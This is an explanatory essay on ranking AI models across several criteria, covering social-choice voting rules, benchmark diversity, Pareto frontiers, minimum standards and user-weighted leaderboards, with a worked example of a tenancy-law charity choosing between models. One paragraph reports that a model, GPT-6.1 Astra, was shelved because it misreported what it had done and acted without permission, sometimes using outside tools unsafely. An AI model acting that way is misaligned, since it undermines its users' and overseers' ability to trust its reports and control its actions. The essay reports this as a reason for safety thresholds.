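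People most often give up the independence condition, and there is a case for doing so. If model A is one place ahead of model B on speed but ten models rank between them on accuracy, the accuracy gap probably matters more. Average ranks use this information, while majority rule ignores it. But the number of models in between is a poor measure of a gap if, say, eight of the ten are versions of the same model.

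### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that some combination of rankings will cause trouble, but not how much trouble existing benchmarks have, which Zhang and Hardt tried to measure. They scored a benchmark's *diversity* from 0, if all its tasks rank the models in the same order, to 1, if the orders vary as much as random ones. They then measured how far the overall ranking could move after changes that should not matter.

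For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. Suppose somebody randomizes half the key of a true-or-false test. A model that scored 90% now scores about 70%, and one that scored 80% scores about 65%. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them halves, so the test counts half as much in the average. An algorithm searched for the share of answers to randomize in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

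| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are older collections of language-understanding tests, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics, science and other subjects. Across the benchmarks studied, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move in the ranking. One OpenLLM model could move 45% of the way through the ranking even when at least half of every answer key had to stay unchanged.

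For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added others from further down. The correlations with diversity were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of these benchmarks, a leading model could move at least half the length of the shortened ranking. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because seven of the eleven benchmarks covered only 26 models. The top fifth was then about five models, so a move of two places was enough.

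These are worst cases found by a search algorithm, and ordinary noise would change the rankings less. Part of the trade-off is also unavoidable. If the models rank in the same order on every task, changing the tasks' weights can't alter the overall ranking, but one task would have been enough. The more the rankings differ between tasks, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights. Adding noise to an answer key indirectly changes those weights, so the large moves on OpenLLM show how much its ranking depended on counting all tasks equally.

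### Rankings with a common line

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that real metrics don't produce every combination, and that majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions when the rankings have the right structure.

The best-known structure of this kind is *single-peakedness*. People's preferences for room temperature are usually single-peaked. Each person has a favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Rankings by several metrics are single-peaked if we can arrange the models in one line so that, for every metric, results get worse with distance from the best model on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule then produces no cycles, provided the number of voters is odd.

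On the human ageing questions in MMLU, for example, the newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, the older version gave the shortest answers, and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. If the models are ordered newer GPT-4, older GPT-4, GPT-3.5, accuracy falls and speed rises from each model to the next, while brevity is best in the middle. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, so it comes first even though each metric has a different winner.

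The formal logic results cannot have this structure. With three models in a line, the middle one can't be last on any metric, because results would then have to get better again on the far side. But GPT-3.5 was last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so none of them can be in the middle.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, each combining a group of models with three to six metrics. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The share was 99.0% when every metric measured accuracy, but those metrics were four slightly different ways of matching the same answers to the same key. When the metrics included time or length, the share fell to 33.1%. Breaking ties alphabetically on every metric also creates some agreement. With random tie-breaking, the overall share was about 30%.

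So single-peaked rankings are most common where the criteria conflict least. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for comparing simpler prediction methods, the criteria were accuracy and two measures of computing time, and none of the datasets had single-peaked rankings. Single-peaked rankings guarantee that majority rule gives a complete ranking without cycles, but majority rule can also give one without them, and it did on 40 of the 80 datasets. On 61, one method beat each of the others by majority.

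### Scores with agreed units

The theorem also assumes that only the order of the models counts. Its conclusion no longer follows if people can agree on how much of one quality is worth how much of another. Suppose a user of the three formal logic models considers one percentage point of accuracy worth 0.02 seconds of waiting or 0.1 bytes of answer length. Then

- value = accuracy in points − 50 × seconds − 10 × bytes

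This gives values of 28.8 for GPT-4, 13.0 for Qwen1.5 and 9.5 for GPT-3.5. There is no cycle, because GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy over GPT-3.5 now counts for much more than its delay of 0.08 seconds. A model's value does not depend on which other models are in the table, so adding a fourth can't change the order of these three.

Agreeing on the units is the hard part, because the right exchange rates depend on the user's needs. For someone who values a point of accuracy at only 0.005 seconds, the multiplier for time rises from 50 to 200 and Qwen1.5 comes first. A capability index such as Epoch's gets a common unit from the data instead, but this works only for benchmarks that mostly reflect one shared ability. It doesn't work for speed and price, because they don't mostly reflect that ability.

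### The rules in Vote'n'Rank

When nobody can agree on units, people still have to choose among rules that use only the order. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, propose eight of them and apply each to the same small leaderboard, with four systems and five tasks:

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | B | B |
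| 3 | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | B | A | A | A |

The rules do not agree on the winner:

| Rule | What it looks for | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | A |
| Borda | Best average rank | B |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | A and B tie |
| Threshold | Fewest last places | C |
| Baldwin | Last system left after repeatedly removing the one with the lowest Borda score | B |
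| Condorcet | A system that beats every other by majority, if there is one | B |
| Copeland | Most majority wins minus majority defeats | B |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat by majority | B |

System A wins under plurality although it comes last on three of the five tasks. C wins under the threshold rule because it never comes last, although it is first only once. Rofin and colleagues recommend plurality for finding the best system on individual criteria, the threshold rule for avoiding poor results, and Borda or Dowdall when every position matters. Someone who wants a system that beats each rival head to head should use one of the last four rules.

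None of the rules satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but some violate it less often than others. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, added the other 28 one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed.

| Rule | Average number of changes | Tied systems in the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 21 |
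| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 0 |

Copeland looks like the best compromise here, with the fewest changes in order and only a few ties. Minimax is almost as stable, but it leaves most of the systems tied, so it is better for picking a winner than for ranking the rest. A plain average of the scores never changed the order, since adding a system doesn't affect the other systems' averages, but it brings back the problem of combining scores measured in different units.

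The choice of rule also affects whether AI systems appear to have overtaken people on these tests, so a headline about "human-level" performance can depend on the use of an average. On GLUE, the human baseline came 15th by average score but second under plurality and Dowdall, because people had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, it came fourth by average score but first under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall. The systems date from 2022 or earlier, so these rankings don't show how people compare with current models.

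All these rules have a further weakness when the voters are metrics, because a quality measured in more ways gets more votes. Rofin and colleagues ranked seven language models by performance, efficiency and fairness, with four measures of efficiency for each task. An unweighted Borda count favoured two efficient compressed models. When the researchers ranked the models separately on each quality and then combined the three rankings with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, ALBERT came first. DeBERTa had the highest average performance.

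A single ranking based on people's votes can leave a large group with none of its preferred models near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers six models on a site like Chatbot Arena and a user who tries only the top three. Suppose 60% of users prefer three concise models to three warmer ones, and the other 40% prefer the warmer ones. By majority, the concise models take the first three places. The paper uses social choice theory, the study of voting rules and other collective decisions, to look for rankings that represent large groups with shared tastes more fairly. For instance, moving one warmer model into the top three would give the 40% a model they like and still leave the majority two of its favourites.

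## How to compare models without naming one overall winner

Any single ranking across several criteria depends on how much each criterion counts. But someone choosing a model rarely needs an exact set of weights. Five steps often settle the choice, or at least narrow it to one clear question:

1. State what the model is for.
2. Choose the criteria that matter for that use.
3. Set minimum standards and reject any model that misses one.
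4. Remove every model that another one dominates.
5. Test how far the choice among the remaining models depends on the weights.

### Three models for one job

Suppose a housing charity wants a model to help its advisers answer questions about tenancy law. It tries three models on 1,000 questions from its own files and counts *confident errors*, which are wrong answers with no warning that they might be wrong.

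| Model | Correct answers | Confident errors | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 8% | $2.00 |
| Q | 84% | 3% | $0.60 |
| R | 80% | 4% | $0.80 |

In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer or gave a wrong answer with a warning.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) adapts a 1995 questionnaire by Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers that helps with the first two steps. The questionnaire asks why anyone wants the evaluation, whose interests prompted it, who will use the results and what the model is for. The charity's answers show why it should count confident errors separately from accuracy. Advisers will probably check an answer that comes with a warning, but they may pass a confident one straight to a tenant.

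Q dominates R, since it is more accurate, makes fewer confident errors and costs less. The charity can therefore remove R whatever weights it prefers. (The gap in confident errors is only one point, which is within the noise on 1,000 questions, so R could still turn out to be slightly better on that criterion.)

Neither P nor Q dominates the other. For every 100 questions, P gives six more correct answers than Q and five more confident errors. If one confident error cancels out w correct answers and cost doesn't matter, P is better when 6 > 5w, or w < 1.2. The charity doesn't need to know w exactly. If its advisers agree that one confident error, which could lead to a tenant losing their home, outweighs two or three correct answers, it should choose Q.

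Cost changes little. P costs $1.40 more per 1,000 questions, so if a correct answer is worth v dollars, P is better when

- v × (60 − 50w) > 1.40

Whether P is worth its price depends almost entirely on how much harm a confident error does. If confident errors did no harm, P would be worth its price once a correct answer was worth 2.3 cents. At w = 1, a correct answer would have to be worth 14 cents, and above w = 1.2, P would not be worth its price at any value of v.

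Noise makes the boundary less sharp. If the charity treats the models' results as independent, P's lead exceeds the 95% margin of error only when w is below about 0.5, and Q's lead does so only when w is above about 2.7. Between those values, the charity needs more questions or a more precise question-by-question comparison to tell which model is better.

### The Pareto frontier

P and Q form the *Pareto frontier* of this group, the set of models that no other model dominates. Dominance gives a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. Here it ranks Q above R but doesn't rank P against either. This doesn't justify listing P and Q as joint winners with R in third place, because someone who cares mostly about confident errors would prefer R to P.

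R is also a useful reserve. If Q's developer withdrew Q, R would join P on the frontier, and the charity would prefer R whenever one confident error mattered more to it than 2.5 correct answers.

Trying different weights can miss a model on the frontier. Suppose a fourth model, S, gets 86% of the questions right and makes confident errors on 6%. No other model dominates it, because it is more accurate than Q and makes fewer confident errors than P. Ignoring cost, S beats Q only if w is below 0.67 and beats P only if w is above 2, so no value of w puts S first. But if the charity required at least 85% correct answers and at most 7% confident errors, S would be the only one of the four to qualify.

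### Minimum standards

Unlike a minimum standard, a weighted score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. If the charity accepts at most 5% confident errors, it should reject P, however accurate or cheap P is. If the charity also requires 85% accuracy, P, Q and R all fail, even though a weighted ranking would still put one of them first. In that case, the charity should keep looking or do without a model.

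The charity can apply minimum standards before or after removing dominated models, because a model that dominates another also meets every standard that the other meets. Noise can also affect whether a model appears to meet a standard. The 95% interval for Q's confident errors ends at about 4%, while R's extends just above 5%, so a cautious charity might accept Q and ask for more evidence on R.

Statisticians use such standards as well. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) sets out criteria for judging Bayesian models. Where fairness is at stake, it treats a model that fails the fairness criteria agreed in its field as invalid, however well the model predicts.

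In September 2026, OpenAI applied a minimum standard to its own model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and decided to work on the safety of future models instead. A weighted average could have hidden both faults behind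 the gains in ability.

### Letting users set the weights

When several models pass every standard and none is at least as good as the others on every criterion, someone has to choose how much weight each criterion gets. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue that people who use models should choose their own weights, because on most leaderboards running costs don't count and an improvement matters only if it changes a model's rank. If the entries on a leaderboard score 78%, 81% and 92%, a small, cheap model that scores 85% could suit many people, but its developer would get little credit for it.

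Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to publish each model's size, speed and energy use, so that visitors can reweight the criteria and filter out models that don't meet their requirements. People who don't know how much weight to give speed, for example, could ask themselves how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Researchers could also infer weights from the models people already use, although companies seldom publish usage data and people often choose without knowing all the facts.

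Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard of this kind for language models. It converts speed, memory, fairness and robustness into points of accuracy. To find the exchange rate for memory, for instance, it sorts the models by accuracy, divides the difference in memory between each pair of neighbours by their difference in accuracy, and averages the results. Then

- Dynascore = sum over all metrics of weight × value / exchange rate

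If the exchange rate is half a gigabyte per point of accuracy, each gigabyte a model saves counts as two points. By default, accuracy gets half the weight and the other four metrics get an eighth each.

On a test of classifying text as positive or negative, the default weights ranked DeBERTa, RoBERTa and T5 first, second and third of seven entries. FastText, a simpler model that runs much faster and needs less memory, came last. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third, replacing T5, but DeBERTa and RoBERTa stayed first and second. Users with either set of priorities could therefore agree on DeBERTa. FastText overtook T5 even though it was right only 53% of the time, against 73% for T5, which shows why minimum standards are useful alongside weights.

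The default exchange rates depend on which models are on the leaderboard, so they reflect what developers have built more than what users want. Applying the formula to the published results makes one point of accuracy worth about 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Leaving out T5, which uses far more memory than the other models, would cut that to about 0.7 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as new models arrive and present the default rates only as a starting point.

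### Several rankings instead of one

When different groups want different things, a site can publish several rankings. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes across 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 others to particular groups, such as Arabic prompts about code. A ranking *covers* a vote if it gave the winning model at least a certain chance of winning, such as 70%. One of their methods builds a small *portfolio* of rankings by starting with the one that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings together covered more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

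This comparison greatly overstates the benefit. Suppose five rankings picked a winner for every pair of models at random, but with great confidence. Each would be right about half the time, and all five would be wrong on only one vote in 32, so together they would cover 97% of votes despite containing no information about people's tastes. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. A portfolio doesn't help a new user who doesn't know which of its rankings to follow.

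The differences between languages are more useful. Grok-4 was among the top five models in the global ranking but ranked last of 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. An Arabic speaker would probably do better with a ranking based on Arabic votes, if there were enough votes and the ranking predicted new ones.

### Finding test questions that match the use

A benchmark called "coding" may contain hardly any code in the language a team uses. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking this. The user describes in ordinary words what they want to use a model for, and a language model writes three sample test questions for that use. The tool then searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark collections for the most similar ones, and a language model removes those that are obviously irrelevant. A search takes about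 five seconds.

For writing functions in Python, 87% of the questions found were relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A team that works in Go can therefore learn little from a high score on coding in general. The language model that judged relevance can be too generous. For uses that already had their own benchmark, its ratings averaged 0.88 out of 1, while those of human experts averaged 0.58. But a plain keyword search showed similar gaps, so the shortage of Go questions is probably real.

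Models can rank differently on two sets of questions about the same topic. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism and again on related questions that the tool found in other benchmarks. Some of the best models on the first test came almost last on questions from HellaSwag. One of those questions gives the start of a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism and asks the model to continue it, which requires little knowledge of the religion. Users should therefore read the questions, as well as check their topic, before trusting a ranking based on them.

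### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker defends a view called *adequacy for purpose*, on which evaluating a model means finding out whether it is good enough for a particular goal, not how closely it matches the world overall. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve their goal. This depends on the users, their methods and their circumstances as well as on the model. A set of equations can be extremely accurate and still fail to explain anything to people who can't follow them. Similarly, Q might be adequate for trained advisers who look up doubtful answers, but not for tenants who consult it alone.

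According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

One objection is that the standard is too demanding, because nobody can test a climate model's forecast for 2100 before 2100. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts that confident conclusions are sometimes hard to reach, partly because observations are limited and models can be opaque. But people can use a model for a less demanding purpose instead. A climate model that can't predict the exact amount of warming may still show which outcomes are possible, and a language model too unreliable to give legal advice may be good enough to find the relevant law.

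Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test of scientific data because the people who produce the data are often not the people who use it. Benchmark designers similarly can't foresee every use of their results. They can describe their questions in detail, but users have to judge whether those questions suit their purpose.

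### When a single index is enough

A single index still has advantages. Someone who wants to know how fast AI has improved since 2020 needs one scale that outlasts any particular benchmark. An index also makes it quicker to choose a model. A person who wants help with a few emails a week would spend more time on the five steps than a slightly better model could save.

An index can also make cherry-picking harder if outsiders fix its benchmarks and weights in advance. A developer who can choose how to weight 20 benchmark scores can often find a combination that puts its own model first. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) examined 27 papers on one new class of models and found that in at least seven, researchers had made choices about design, metrics or thresholds after evaluating their models. One team had added its headline metric after the original evaluation. Letting users set an index's weights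 makes cherry-picking easier again, because a company can advertise whichever weights favour its model.

There is also evidence that a single ranking predicts much of how models rank on individual benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' published scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. They fitted a single ability scale with some benchmarks left out, then compared how the scale ranked the models with how the omitted benchmarks ranked them. The average Spearman's rho was 0.80 for a broad group of models and 0.84 for those with more scores. If scores are normally distributed, a scale with correlations this high orders about four in five pairs of models correctly, although it would do worse among closely matched leaders.

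Using all the available benchmarks predicted rankings better than using a selection of ten, but a large collection often contains near-duplicates, which count several times under equal weights. Lin and Lin therefore compare the benchmarks' descriptions and give each one the weight

- weight = 1 / (sum of its similarities to every benchmark, including itself)

A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1. If there are five identical copies of a benchmark, each gets 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark.

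To test this, Lin and Lin added four copies of an existing benchmark and refitted the scale. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under the new ones, though one model moved 44 places. When only a quarter of the models scored on the original also had scores on the copies, the new weights did slightly worse than equal ones, because the benchmark had a fifth of its intended weight for models scored only on the original. Calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it had scores for solved this. The new weights did not clearly improve predictions, so their main benefit is to reduce the influence of duplicates on the ranking.

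A single index is enough when the candidates' scores are far apart, the work depends mostly on general ability, and no single weakness could do serious harm. It can also narrow a hundred models to a handful worth testing. But it can't replace a minimum standard. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have done well on an index of capability.

### What a report can claim from one metric

The charity could report that P answered 90% of its 1,000 tenancy questions correctly and Q 84%, a difference of 6 points with a 95% interval from 3 to 9. If the questions are typical of those its advisers receive, it could add that P will probably be more accurate on new ones. Other common wordings claim more than the charity measured:

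| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 90% correct for P, 84% for Q | P was more accurate on these questions | P is the better model |
| 3% confident errors for Q, 8% for P | Q made fewer confident errors on these questions | Q is safe |
| 3% confident errors for Q, 4% for R | The test found no clear difference | Q and R are equally reliable |
| $0.60 for Q, $0.80 for R, $2.00 for P | Q was the cheapest of the three when tested | Q is the best value |

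"P is the most accurate model for tenancy law" would also go too far, because the charity tested only three models.

Readers also need to know the models' versions and settings, the date of the test, how many models or versions the testers tried, and whether they chose the metric before seeing the results. Many papers omit even the margin of error. In the *Typed Decision Models* audit, 12 of the 27 papers gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results.
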